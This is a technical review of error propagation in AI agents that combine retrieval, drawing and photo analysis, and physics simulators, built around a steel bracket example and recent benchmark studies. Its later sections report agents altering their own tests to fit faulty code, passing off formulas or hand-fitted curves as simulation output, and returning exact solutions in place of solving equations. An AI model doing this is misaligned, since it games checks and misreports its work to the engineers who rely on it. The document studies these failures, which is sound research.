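# Reliability and oversight of AI agents that combine document retrieval, image analysis and physical simulators

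## What the pipeline consists of and where errors enter

Simulators are programs that numerically solve physical equations, such as those for fluid flow, stress or heat. Engineers and scientists use them to predict how a bridge or a reactor will behave before it is built. Most of the work is in reading drawings, looking up the required input format, writing the input, running the program and interpreting the results. Since about 2024, research groups have been giving this work to AI agents.

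An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Its requests to outside programs are called tool calls, and the programs' output comes back to the model as text or images. An agent for simulation work may have a search tool for manuals and papers, a model that reads images, and the simulator itself. Few published systems have all three, so most evidence on reliability comes from systems with one or two. In any of these systems, an early mistake can pass through every later step and produce a precise, plausible number that is wrong.

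For example, a user uploads a drawing of a steel bracket and asks whether it will carry 500 newtons (roughly the weight of a 50 kg person) at its free end. The bracket is a flat bar, 240 mm long, with 40 mm fixed in a wall and 200 mm sticking out. It is 30 mm wide and 10 mm high. For a bar this simple, a textbook formula gives the peak stress as 6FL/(bh²), where F is the force, L the free length, b the width and h the height. The result is 200 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre). Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250 MPa, so the bracket holds, but with little margin. This is a good test case because anyone can check each step by hand, without a simulator.

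### The manual

Suppose the agent uses Abaqus, a commercial program for stress analysis. It first needs to find out what input format Abaqus requires. It does this by retrieval, which means finding passages in a document collection and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the usual method. The retriever maps the question and all the passages into a shared "embedding space" and returns the few passages closest to the question. An embedding is a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. That model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. To compare two vectors, the retriever usually computes their cosine similarity by multiplying matching entries, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the lengths of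 both vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Embeddings capture what a passage is about but are much worse at details. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number (for example, 20% and 5%). On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The test sentences came from finance, but manuals are also full of numbers, including the software version.

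*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows how retrieval can fail when documentation covers several versions of the same software. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, one component gained a parameter in version 2.1. For a question about that parameter in version 2.0, a standard retriever ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, and the top pages described a parameter that 2.0 does not have. On 869 questions about software documentation, four language models answered 34 to 58% correctly with plain retrieval and 84 to 94% with a system that tracks versions. The question set deliberately over-represents version questions, so these results do not give error rates for everyday use. Much of the gain came from simply restricting the search to the right document and version, which raised accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini from about 40% to 85.5%. Simulators have the same problem because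 their input formats change between releases, and *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) warns of plausible-looking input in obsolete syntax.

An agent can search again after retrieving the wrong passage, but only if it has some sign that the passage is wrong. A page from an adjacent version of the same document is easy to mistake for the right one because it also looks relevant.

### The drawing

Next the agent passes the drawing to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model typically cuts the picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector, and feeds the vectors to a language model together with the words of the question. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece. No step in this process measures the drawing, so the model produces the "200 mm" in its answer the same way it produces any other phrase.

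*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete engineering drawings, with strict marking. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65%; the test did not include the GPT-6 series. Resolution was part of the problem. When four of the models received enlarged, overlapping crops along with the full sheet, their combined score rose from 36% to 49%. In a coded sample of errors, 47% were in working out how parts relate to each other, 17% were in attaching information to the right object, and only 12% were in reading a local detail.

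In the bracket example, such an error occurs when the model reads "30" and "10" correctly but assigns them to the wrong sides, so the calculation treats the bar as standing on its edge. The formula then gives 67 MPa, which is a third of the true stress but still a plausible value. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) lists two more misreadings: confusing span with total length and mistaking the load direction. For the bracket, taking 240 mm as the free length would put the stress at 240 MPa, and the agent would report that the bracket was close to failure.

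### The input deck

A drawing must be converted into an input deck before a simulator can use it. The deck is the file or files that specify the geometry, materials, boundary conditions and numerical settings. Many systems first write the extracted values to a structured, readable intermediate file, so that a person or a program can check them before the deck is written. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026), which goes from a drawing to an Abaqus run, writes an intermediate file that lists the points of the structure and the members between them, then the materials, loads and boundary conditions.

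Boundary conditions specify what happens at the edges of the model. For the bracket, the end in the wall cannot move or rotate. If the agent treats that end as a hinge, the bar swings freely and a static analysis has no proper solution. VFEAgent tests for this error with an automatic check (often called a gate) that a result must pass before the next step. An unnecessary support would pass the same check because it only makes the structure more stable. A correctly formatted file can also have the wrong contents. On the system's benchmark, 90% of the intermediate files had the right format, but the score for finding the boundary conditions was 0.60 out of 1, and for the connections between points 0.65.

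Errors also enter when information is missing. If the drawing does not name the material, the agent could ask the user, but a language model can just as easily fill in a typical value, such as a yield strength of 250 MPa for steel. If the bracket is a soft aluminium alloy that yields at 150 MPa, it will bend, and nothing in the input deck will distinguish the invented number from the others. Only a provenance record, a log of where each value came from and which step produced or changed it, would show that no document contained it. When a drawing has no dimensions, VFEAgent keeps the relative positions of the points but not the absolute size. That is reasonable for some purposes, but not for checking whether a part holds 500 newtons, because a bracket half as large in every direction has four times the stress under the same load.

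Unit errors are harder to notice. Abaqus has no built-in system of units, according to its *Units* page, so users enter numbers without units and must keep them consistent. The *UNIT SYSTEM* option lets them declare units for translation into other file formats, but this doesn't affect the simulation. In millimetres and newtons, the stiffness of steel is 210,000 MPa. An agent that copies 210,000,000,000 from a table in pascals makes the steel a million times too stiff. A reviewer who checks only the stress will miss the error, because in a bar held at one end the stress from a given load does not depend on stiffness. The bracket's peak stress stays at 200 MPa, while its deflection drops from 2.5 mm to 2.5 millionths of a millimetre.

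### The run, the plot and the report

To solve the equations, the simulator divides the bracket into a mesh of many small blocks and approximates the solution inside each. "Convergence" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The solver converges when its repeated corrections to the solution become small enough to stop, whereas mesh convergence means that using smaller blocks no longer changes the answer. The solver can converge on a mesh far too coarse to represent bending, and the log will still show a successful run.

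In 45% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues recorded for general-purpose models on the same tasks, the script set up the whole model but did not submit the job or wait for it. Such a script ends without running the solver and leaves no results. This is harmless if the agent notices that the file is missing, but if results from an earlier run are still in the folder, the agent may mistake them for new ones. That is one reason to give every run its own folder, as VFEAgent does.

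If the run does finish, the agent may get its result as a coloured stress plot, and the vision-language model must again read a picture, this time with a colour scale, units and perhaps a logarithmic axis. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) reports a case from published physics figures. One figure plotted the square of the quantity that the researchers wanted. If both the model and the program that processed its output took the square root, or if neither did, a correct reading ended up wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. The researchers then had the model return only the plotted values and the name of the quantity, and left the conversion to deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. The error on that figure fell to about 10%.

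Finally, the agent writes a report that, with the sides swapped, gives a peak stress of 66.7 MPa and a safety factor of 3.7. The decimals come from the solver's arithmetic and don't indicate how accurately the agent read the drawing.

### Loud and silent errors

Some of these errors are loud, meaning that they stop the run. *CFDLLMBench*, a 2025 benchmark for fluid simulation, lists typical examples, such as files that are missing and boundary conditions for surfaces that do not exist in the mesh. A silent error leaves the run looking successful, with no crash or warning. The same mistake can be loud or silent depending on its size. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. A step of 3 femtoseconds instead of the requested 2 silently corrupts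 the result, while a step of 10 crashes the program.

Errors that crash a run are easy to fix, because the agent can read the message, edit the input file and try again. This loop doesn't catch silent errors, which produce no message, so they make up most of the mistakes that remain. With better models, a larger share of errors also seems to be silent. In *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of agents on molecular simulations, weaker models failed early in the pipeline, while stronger ones got past those stages and then produced a physically wrong simulation or took a wrong value from a completed one.

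A simulation can run to completion and still solve the wrong problem. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often this happens in MOOSE, an open-source simulation platform. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each wrote input decks for 220 requests, from text alone and in a single attempt. Of the decks that ran, 41 to 60% described a different problem from the expert's reference. The share was 39 to 56% among those that ran to the end, so finishing a run was little more evidence of correctness than starting one. In a second setup, the figure was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off, which probably makes them look worse than in normal use.

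These differences usually had a large effect on the solution. Song and colleagues solved a subset of the decks and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of the 63 faulty decks, 56 were off by more than 1%, typically by more than the size of the solution itself, compared with 6 of the 48 decks that had passed every check. A solver that converges has solved some system of equations, but not necessarily the intended one. If a deck leaves out a heat source or treats an insulated wall as absorbing, the equations can still be solved, and the resulting picture looks smooth and believable.

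### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished between verification, which means checking that a simulation program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means checking that those equations are right for the real system. For the bracket, they can verify the simulation by comparing the stress with 6FL/(bh²), or by refining the mesh until the answer settles. To validate it, they can hang a weight on a real bracket and take measurements, which may show that the wall gives a little and the "fixed" end is not completely fixed. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, stresses that only physical observation can show whether a model is adequate. In practice, people use the two terms more loosely. According to Machine Design, ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, published a terminology standard in 2022 to deal with the inconsistency. Papers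 on agents tend to call almost any check "validation".

With the swapped sides, the program correctly solves the right equations for a steel bar, but for the wrong bar, so the error fits neither category. A test on the real bracket would reveal the mistake, but only after someone has made the bracket. As Song and colleagues point out, verification and validation both assume that the input states the problem the user meant, which was a fair assumption as long as the user wrote it. When an agent writes the input, someone also has to establish that the simulation is the one the user asked for. An automatic check of this is a fidelity check. A physics check instead tests whether a result obeys physical constraints such as conservation of mass. The swapped bracket passes a physics check because the wall pushes back with 500 newtons whichever way the bar lies.

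### The arithmetic of a chain

The bracket's pipeline has six steps: retrieval, drawing, deck, run, plot and report. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all six are right in 73.5% of cases (0.95⁶), so more than a quarter of the reports contain an error. If checks catch and repair 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and all six steps are right in about 94% of cases (0.99⁶).

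The steps will not be equally reliable, and the weakest one lowers the overall success rate the most. Replacing one of the 95% figures with 60% (VFEAgent's score for boundary conditions, loosely treated as a probability) lowers the product without checks to 46%.

The assumption that errors are independent is the bigger problem. Often the same language model does most of the steps, and if it misinterprets a request once, it may do so again. Errors that occur together can increase the share of chains with no errors. With six steps that are each 95% reliable, that share can range from 70%, if no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 95%, if they always occur together. But these errors are harder to notice, because errors with a common cause tend to be consistent with each other. An agent that wrongly treats the bar as standing on its edge will accept a plot that shows it that way. Researchers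 have also planted single errors in chains of agents to measure how far they spread.

The 94% figure also assumes that checks work equally well at every step. If the checks use the model's reading of the drawing as their reference, they cannot catch an error in that reading. The figure then falls to 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or about 90%, and wrong reports rise from roughly 6 in 100 to 10 in 100.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides good evidence that this happens. In the study, agents wrote and tested code for stress and vibration problems, without any drawings to read. Of the 249 submissions examined, all of which had failed an independent evaluation, 71 (28.5%) had been tested by the agent with tests that shared an error or an unproven assumption with the code. For instance, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter, used the same misinterpretation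 to compute the expected results, and passed its own tests. In 30 cases the agent altered the test, or its reading of the outcome, to fit the faulty code. Because the sample contains only failures, 28.5% is not the general rate at which tests miss errors in this way, but it shows that the 80% in the calculation above cannot be taken for granted.

Hamdi and colleagues also tried a separate tester, which saw the task but not the source code. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. Working alone, the two models reached 68.8% and 79.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the pair, because each model working alone had only one pass and could not run its code.

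A separate check still depends on a correct specification. Song and colleagues wrote deterministic code that reads the equations off a MOOSE deck and compares them with a specification, without using a language model. When the specification was the model's own reading of the request, repairs based on the check sometimes made the decks worse. With GPT-5.4 mini, 35 decks scored lower after the repair. In 28 of these, the model had misread the request, so it removed a supposed error and introduced real ones to match the faulty specification. With the expert's specification, the same check outperformed the models' self-checks for all four models in that comparison.

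## From a photograph to a stress analysis: how reading errors pass through a simulator

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) had AI agents analyse a real bracket from a photograph and measured the bracket afterwards. The measurements let readers trace a misread dimension through the simulator and into the final report.

The part is an L-shaped shelf bracket made of zinc-plated steel. The only input was one photograph of a hand holding it against a wall. Nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the dimensions, built a mesh, ran seven simulations in the open-source program CalculiX and wrote an engineering report. This took 22 minutes and cost about $1. The system combined image analysis with a simulator, but Wilke describes no document search. This is a single demonstration, so it shows how errors can spread but not how often.

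The photograph gave no dimensions, material or load, so the agents had to infer all of them. They assumed mild steel, with a yield strength of 200 MPa, based on the plating and the type of product. They chose a load of 200 N (about 20 kg) as typical for a household shelf and spread it evenly over the horizontal arm. A safety factor of 1.5 limits the allowable stress to 133 MPa. The report gives a stress of 480 MPa at the bend and states that the bracket fails.

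### Extracted and measured dimensions

The agent that read the photograph attached a ±15% band to every dimension to express its confidence. Half of the measured values fell outside these bands.

| Dimension (mm) | Extracted | Measured | Error | Measured value within band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 | 150 | −17% | No |
| Width | 25 | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| Thickness | 2.5 | 3.0 | −17% | No |
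| Inner bend radius | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Outer bend radius | 5.5 | 6.0 | −8% | Yes |
| Hole diameter | 5.0 | 6.0 | −17% | No |
| Countersink diameter | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Hole 1, distance from edge | 25 | 12.5 | +100% | No |
| Hole 2, distance from edge | 62.5 | 68.5 | −9% | Yes |
| Hole 3, distance from edge | 100 | 119.5 | −16% | No |

(Wilke's text speaks of eleven geometric parameters, but the paper's table has these ten, plus the mass and weight calculated from them, which are both 31% too low.)

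Wilke calls the bands plausibility tags rather than confidence intervals because the agent had nothing to calibrate them against. That description is fair, but it means the bands aren't very useful. The agent read the width exactly and got the first hole position wrong by a factor of two, yet both have a band of ±15%. A reviewer with time to check only three dimensions could not tell from the bands which three to pick.

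The agent had also estimated the geometry from the size of the hand, from proportions and from standard products, and the three estimates agreed to within 25%. But they all came from the same model and the same photograph, and a tolerance of 25% is too loose to reveal an error of 17%.

A single photograph does not determine an object's size, because a small object close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) tested how well vision-language models estimate dimensions from photographs. They photographed 70 everyday scenes, measured the objects with a tape and asked 12 models with downloadable weights 331 questions about dimensions. The best two models came within 10% of the true value in 30.8% of cases. ChatGPT 5.5 reached 36.9% without seeing the photographs, and a person who saw them reached 39.3%.

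The models seem to rely heavily on recognising an object and recalling how big such objects usually are. When Meivar and colleagues enlarged the object in the image by a factor of 1.4, no model's typical estimate changed. When they replaced the object with a different one, the accuracy of one of the two best models fell by 20 percentage points. The images did help on a larger set of nine common object types, where the two largest models beat the text-only answers. The test did not include Claude Opus 4.6.

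An object of known size in the photograph helps a model estimate dimensions. In *Detection and Measurement of Hailstones with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the best model had a mean error of 0.75 cm when the photograph included a hand and 1.73 cm when it had no explicit scale. All the models underestimated the hailstones' size on average. Wilke's photograph also includes a hand, but the readings for the arm, the thickness and the hole diameter were still too small.

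A wrong scale alone can't explain the error in the bracket's dimensions, though, because it would shrink them all by the same factor, and here the width is right but the length is wrong. The arm's length is five times its width in the extracted dimensions and six times its width in the real bracket. Depending on the camera angle, a program might have been able to measure that ratio in pixels without knowing the scale.

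### What the simulator does to an error

For an arm held at the bend, with a load P spread evenly along it, the peak stress is 3PL/(bt²), where L is the length, b the width and t the thickness. This is half the peak stress that the same load would cause if it were applied at the tip. The deflection of the tip is proportional to (L/t)³. A 1% error in reading the thickness therefore changes the stress by about 2% and the deflection by about 3%.

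With the extracted dimensions, the formula gives the 480 MPa in the agents' report. Wilke did not repeat the analysis with the measured dimensions, but the formula gives 400 MPa for them, so the agents overstated the stress by 20%. The formula gives a deflection of 7.5 mm with either set, because the agent read both the length and the thickness one sixth too small, which leaves L/t at 50. The simulation gave 10.77 mm because the bend and the part of the bracket on the wall also flex. The bracket fails with either set of dimensions, so the report's main conclusion still holds.

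This was luck. Suppose the agent had made the same error in the length but had also read the thickness 20% too high, as 3.6 mm. Wilke did not run this case; the numbers come only from the two formulas. The calculated stress would drop to 231 MPa, or 58% of the true value, and the calculated deflection to 2.5 mm, a third of the true value. Under 200 N the bracket would still fail the strength check. Under 100 N, however, it would pass with a calculated stress of 116 MPa, although the real stress would be 200 MPa, where the steel begins to yield.

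The ±15% bands on length and thickness together also allow a wide range of results, with stress anywhere from 309 to 764 MPa and deflection from 3 to almost 19 mm. The true stress of 400 MPa is inside that range, even though the true length and thickness are both outside their bands.

None of the seven simulations covered this range. They varied the supports, the load, the stiffness of the steel and the mesh, but all used an arm of 125 mm and a thickness of 2.5 mm. Peak stress ranged from 799 MPa to 4,153 MPa. None of this spread comes from the dimensions that the agent misread, although it could be mistaken for a thorough treatment of uncertainty.

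The two errors also stopped offsetting each other once the agents redesigned the bracket. The agents doubled the thickness to 5 mm, and because this was a design choice and not a reading, it carried no error to offset the underestimated arm length. The simulation of the new version gave a stress of 156.6 MPa and a deflection of 1.55 mm. Using the formulas to rescale these results to the real arm length gives about 188 MPa and 2.7 mm. The margin against yielding falls from 28% to 6%, so the recommended bracket, built at its real length, would be much weaker than the report describes.

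### Four checks, one set of dimensions

Wilke's system has four automatic checks. Each can reject a result, pass it, or give it a conditional pass, which lets the work continue but logs a warning for the engineer. No check sent any work back to an earlier agent.

In the first, a reviewing agent compares the mesh with the photograph. It counts the holes, checks that the two arms join properly at the bend and traces the outline for gaps. This can reveal a missing hole but not a wrong arm length, because a bracket with a 125 mm arm has the same number of holes as one with a 150 mm arm and an equally continuous outline. The reviewer also used the same model and photograph as the agent that had estimated the dimensions, so it had no better information about the length. Wilke argues that giving the two agents different instructions is enough to expose errors that a single agent would miss. One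 run is too few to test that claim, but in this one the reviewer missed all five wrong dimensions.

The second check repeats a simulation on a coarser mesh to see whether the answer changes. This tests the mesh, but a simulation of the wrong bracket can converge as well as one of the right bracket. The third compares the simulation with bounds from a hand calculation, which would catch a load in the wrong units or a badly built model. But the agent that did the hand calculation also used 125 mm and 2.5 mm, so the comparison could only confirm that the simulation was correct for those dimensions.

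The fourth check compares the results with the limits of a design code for cold-formed steel. It correctly rejected the original bracket, but it gave the redesigned one a conditional pass on strength even though the stress, 156.6 MPa, exceeds the allowable 133 MPa. The paper then calls the redesign adequate for holding a shelf. A reviewer can find this problem by comparing two numbers in the same row of the results.

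Wilke takes the absence of repeat rounds as a sign that the agents communicate effectively. But checks that have no independent information about the bracket would probably also trigger no repeat rounds. Wilke does acknowledge as a limitation that the checks themselves rely on a language model, so they need checking too.

### The peak stress that was out of bounds

The third check did find a discrepancy. The hand calculation put the stress between 300 and 1,000 MPa, but the peak stress was above that range in six of the seven runs. The agent attributed this to a singularity and gave a conditional pass.

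A singularity is a point where the idealised equations have no finite stress. It can occur at the edge of a region that the model holds perfectly still. The simulator still reports a stress there, but the value keeps rising as the mesh gets finer and has no physical meaning. In Wilke's model, the peak stress is next to a screw hole, where the model holds the metal completely rigid, whereas a real screw in a wall gives a little.

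The explanation is plausible, but two meshes aren't enough to prove it. Between the coarse and the fine mesh, the peak rose from 1,166 to 1,651 MPa while the deflection changed by only 2.7%, as expected with a singularity. Engineers also routinely disregard such peaks and use the stress a short distance away. However, holes concentrate stress in real metal too, and a coarse mesh underestimates that effect, so a genuine peak would also have risen. A third, even finer mesh could have distinguished the two, because a genuine peak levels off. The explanation made no difference to the verdict on the original bracket, since 480 MPa is far above the limit anyway. But if a bracket were close to the limit, the same explanation could lead someone to dismiss a real overload at the screw hole.

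There are also two discrepancies that a singularity does not explain. One is that the deflection with the load at the tip was 33.75 mm, while the hand calculation gave an upper limit of 25 mm. A singularity hardly affects deflections.

The other error appears when the runs are compared. Moving a 200 N load from an even spread to the tip doubles the bending at the root of the arm. In a linear model with the same mesh and supports, the stress near the screws should then roughly double, even if it is singular, and the deflection should grow by a factor of 2.67 at most. The reported factors are 2.52 for the stress and 3.13 for the deflection. Wilke presents them as the effect of the load type, but simple beam theory suggests that at least one of the two runs did not apply the load as described. The published results don't show which. An error like this has nothing to do with the photograph, and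 the agent could have caught it with a hand calculation if it had compared the ratios as well as the bounds.

### Where the engineer comes in

Wilke responds to the wrong dimensions by arguing that a qualified engineer must review and sign every such analysis. The true dimensions cannot be recovered from one photograph, so they have to come from the engineer's measurements. Wilke presents the values outside the bands as the main evidence that the system needs an engineer.

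This is right about who should be responsible, but it puts the measurement at the end. By then the agents have built the mesh, run seven simulations, proposed a redesign and simulated that as well, all with the wrong arm length. Measuring the length and thickness beforehand would take a minute or two with a ruler and a caliper. A finished report with a mesh of 171,504 nodes and references to clauses of a design code also gives a reviewer little reason to doubt the first number in it. The agents did rank thickness as one of the two largest sources of uncertainty, which would lead an engineer to check one of the right dimensions. AutoSAM, a system for reactor models, instead lets people check the extracted values before the simulation.

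Wilke also wants the agents to learn from corrections. Each correction becomes a rule in an agent's memory to prefer the measured value to its own estimate for similar inputs. This should help if the agent sees the same bracket again, but it is less clear why knowing that this arm was 150 mm long would help with a different bracket. Wilke has completed only the first cycle and does not claim that errors shrink over repeated cycles.

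### Reading the drawing again when something does not fit

Unlike a photograph of a bracket, an engineering drawing often contains the same fact more than once, so a program can find misreadings by looking for contradictions.

Zhang and colleagues built a simple form of this into VFEAgent. It checks that the extracted data is in the right format, the structure is stable, the material values are in a plausible range and every dimension on the drawing appears in the extracted structure. If a check fails, the data goes back to the agent that interpreted the drawing. In their tests, all of the system's scripts ran to completion, but it scored low on boundary conditions and connections. Many wrong structures are stable and plausible, so they can pass checks this general.

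*BlueprintAgent* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific rules. It converts scanned blueprints of reinforced-concrete buildings into input for OpenSees, a structural analysis program. GPT-5.4 reads the sheets with help from text recognition and image processing. Programs then check the extracted building against rules such as "a beam must end on a column or another support". The labels on the drawing provide further tests. In Chinese structural drawings, KL8(4) means frame beam number 8 with four spans, so an extracted beam with only three spans conflicts with that label.

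When a rule fails, the program leaves the structural model unchanged and writes a record that names the beam, the rule and the evidence. The language model then looks at that part of the sheet again and can revise the entry, mark it as uncertain for a person to check, or accept it as a legitimate exception. Real buildings do contain such exceptions, such as balcony beams with a free end.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 300 sheets from 20 building projects. They scored the beams with F1, which combines the share of extracted beams that are correct with the share of real beams that the system found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5.4 alone, given whole sheets, scored 0.301. A fixed sequence of tools scored 0.820, an agent that could choose its tools but got no feedback from the rules scored 0.768, and the full system scored 0.994.

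To test whether the gain came from the rules alone, without a second look at the drawing, the researchers applied the same rules to five of the projects only after the agent had finished. The score rose from 0.789 to 0.851, compared with 0.961 for the full system. Most of the difference was in beams that the agent had missed. A rule can show that a beam is missing, but finding where it runs requires going back to the drawing. The system resolved 23 of the 32 conflicts that needed a second look. The full system also did better than the agent without feedback when Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen 3.6 Plus replaced GPT-5.4, though by a smaller margin.

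In the near-perfect score, a beam counts as correct if it has the right name and end points, whatever its depth and width. A system could therefore score very well and still misread the dimensions that most affect stress and deflection. One building passed all the consistency checks and ran in OpenSees, yet its top floor moved by an abnormal amount. Xu and colleagues recommend that an engineer review the results before use.

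Most of the rules concern how the parts fit together, so they would not have helped with Wilke's bracket, where an arm that is 25 mm too short breaks none of them. One rule, however, compares the ratio of neighbouring spans in pixels with the ratio of the dimensions printed next to them, and reports a conflict if the two differ by more than 15%. Without this rule, the beam score fell to 0.828. A similar test on the bracket would have compared a ratio of five with a ratio of six. That difference is just over the tolerance, so the test would have reported a conflict if the photograph was taken from straight ahead.

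### Measuring before interpreting

Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei (2026), in *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection*, go further and do not let the vision-language model measure anything that ordinary code can. Their system converts framing plans, which are floor drawings that show columns, beams and walls, into draft finite-element models. Drawing software usually exports these plans as PDFs that store each line by its coordinates. A program can calculate a line's length from the coordinates, while a vision-language model has to estimate it from an image of the page. On a 1:100 plan, an error of 3 mm on paper moves a column by 30 cm.

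The program first works out the drawing's scale. It pairs each printed dimension it finds with the line it belongs to, then divides the dimension by the line's length on paper. A label of 6,000 mm on a line 60 mm long gives a scale of 100. The program takes the median of these results, discards values far from it and averages the rest, so one wrong pairing has little effect. It then uses fixed rules about how drafters draw columns, beams and walls to identify them.

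Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the plan only after this, with the detected parts marked in colour. It can propose 12 kinds of edits, such as deleting a beam or moving a column, and code checks each proposal before applying it. For example, the code adds a beam only if at least 9 of 15 points along its length lie on a line in the drawing. A second call to the model then reviews the changes. If none of them pass, the layout stays as it was.

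On 50 test plans that Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei had not used during development, the scale was never off by more than 0.1%. The system found all the walls and braces, 92% of the columns and 89% of the beams, and at least 96% of its detections in every class were real. Almost all the missed columns were on plans where part of the building stands at an angle to the rest. Plans from real design offices would probably be harder, because the same program generated all the plans and the detection rules encode many of its drafting conventions. The researchers did not run any of the resulting models in a solver.

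The approach depends on lines and text that a program can read. With a scanned plan, the vision-language model has to read the printed dimensions itself, and a plausible misreading can pass the checks. A photograph like Wilke's has no printed dimensions, so the only way to get them is to measure the real object.

In a separate experiment, Talebi-Kalaleh and Mei deliberately damaged the extracted layouts of three plans and had the system repair each damaged layout three times. When they changed the scale, the system restored it in all nine attempts. This task was easier because the code could still use the printed dimensions. When they added, removed and moved parts of the building, only five of nine repairs met all the criteria. The system removed all 36 invented parts and put all nine displaced columns back in place, but it restored none of the six deleted beams. In its own review, the system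 accepted every result, including the four failed repairs.

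## Experiments that plant one error in a chain of agents

When a pipeline produces a wrong result, it is often hard to tell where the error started. Researchers therefore plant an error at a known step, let the rest of the chain run and count what goes wrong. Software engineers call this method fault injection. The planted errors are usually small. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), for instance, a language model changes only one name, relation, date or quantity in a text.

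The experiments below use text, arithmetic or everyday software such as databases. None involves a physical simulator, a drawing or a photograph, so their error rates don't apply to simulation work. Their findings about how errors spread and what stops them may still apply.

### How far a wrong number travels

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 chains of three to seven arithmetic steps, each using the result of the one before. They planted one error near the start of each chain and counted the later steps that came out wrong. The 750 runs cover five types of error at five chain lengths, with 30 runs per combination. The table gives the average number of corrupted later steps.

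| Type of planted error | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context pollution, conflicting outputs, premature action (each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Tool error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Context pollution means false information in the agent's input. Conflicting outputs are results from two sub-agents that disagree, and premature action means going ahead before the necessary information is there. These three types corrupted every later step in every run. (The paper places the error at "stage 1", but a chain of three had only one corrupted later step, so the numbering probably starts at zero and the error entered at the second step.)

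Ambiguous delegation is an unclear instruction about what to calculate. In separate runs, the agent guessed the intended operation and reached the right final answer 30% of the time. Tool errors did not spread, because the agent noticed the tool had failed and did the arithmetic itself.

The complete spread of the first three types is partly a result of the design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A sum that includes a wrong number will be wrong. In other pipelines, some errors do not reach the final output. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) planted faults in document-retrieval systems, and judges who did not know the faults' locations confirmed one at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs. An error in a simulation's input can also affect one output but not another, as when a wrong stiffness leaves the bracket's stress unchanged but makes its deflection wrong.

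Trying again did not help the agent recover from the first three types of error, because the false information was still there the second time. Chen and colleagues then gave the agent the correct value from the previous step and allowed it to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the planted errors, excluding tool errors. With the same permission but without the correct value, it rarely noticed the errors and recovered from 8%, about as many as with no help. The comparison used only 24 pairs of runs, but the gap is large.

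*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for tools that return wrong numbers without an error message. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74% of cases, and adding a language-model judge with no independent evidence only reduced this to about 70%. For an agent that reads drawings, the equivalent of the correct value would be a dimension someone has measured.

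### When the agent replaces the tool

The agent recovered from all the tool errors because the sums were easy. When Chen and colleagues presented the same arithmetic as the steps of a loan application, it recovered from only 70% of the errors.

The rescue is not available with a simulator. For Wilke's shelf bracket, the solver had to handle about half a million simultaneous equations, three for each node of the mesh, which a language model cannot do by hand. If the simulator fails, the agent can fix the run, report that it has no result, or substitute an estimate.

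Such an estimate would itself be an error, because it leaves out the effects that the simulation was supposed to calculate. Even for the shelf bracket, the textbook formula gave a deflection about 30% below the simulated one, and there is no comparable formula for the air flow around a car. If the agent passes the estimate on as a simulation result, every later step will treat it as one, however accurate it is.

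Agents sometimes make this substitution. In *PRBench* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the results of physics papers. When their code crashed, did not converge or ran too slowly, some filled the output files with simplified formulas, fixed values or curves fitted by hand. In one quantum-physics task, the data in several figures was off by orders of magnitude. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, found four runs with the flow simulator OpenFOAM in which the agent delivered a formula or a small calculation of its own instead of the simulation.

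An agent's substitute for the requested computation can even give the correct answer. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, examined 1,450 runs in which an agent on GPT-5.2 had to write programs that solve equations numerically. The agent passed 80% of them, but about one in ten of the passing programs returned the exact solution without solving the equation. This was possible because the data in such test problems determine the exact solution, which nobody knows in advance for a real design problem. When the prompt forbade the shortcut, every passing program solved the equation.

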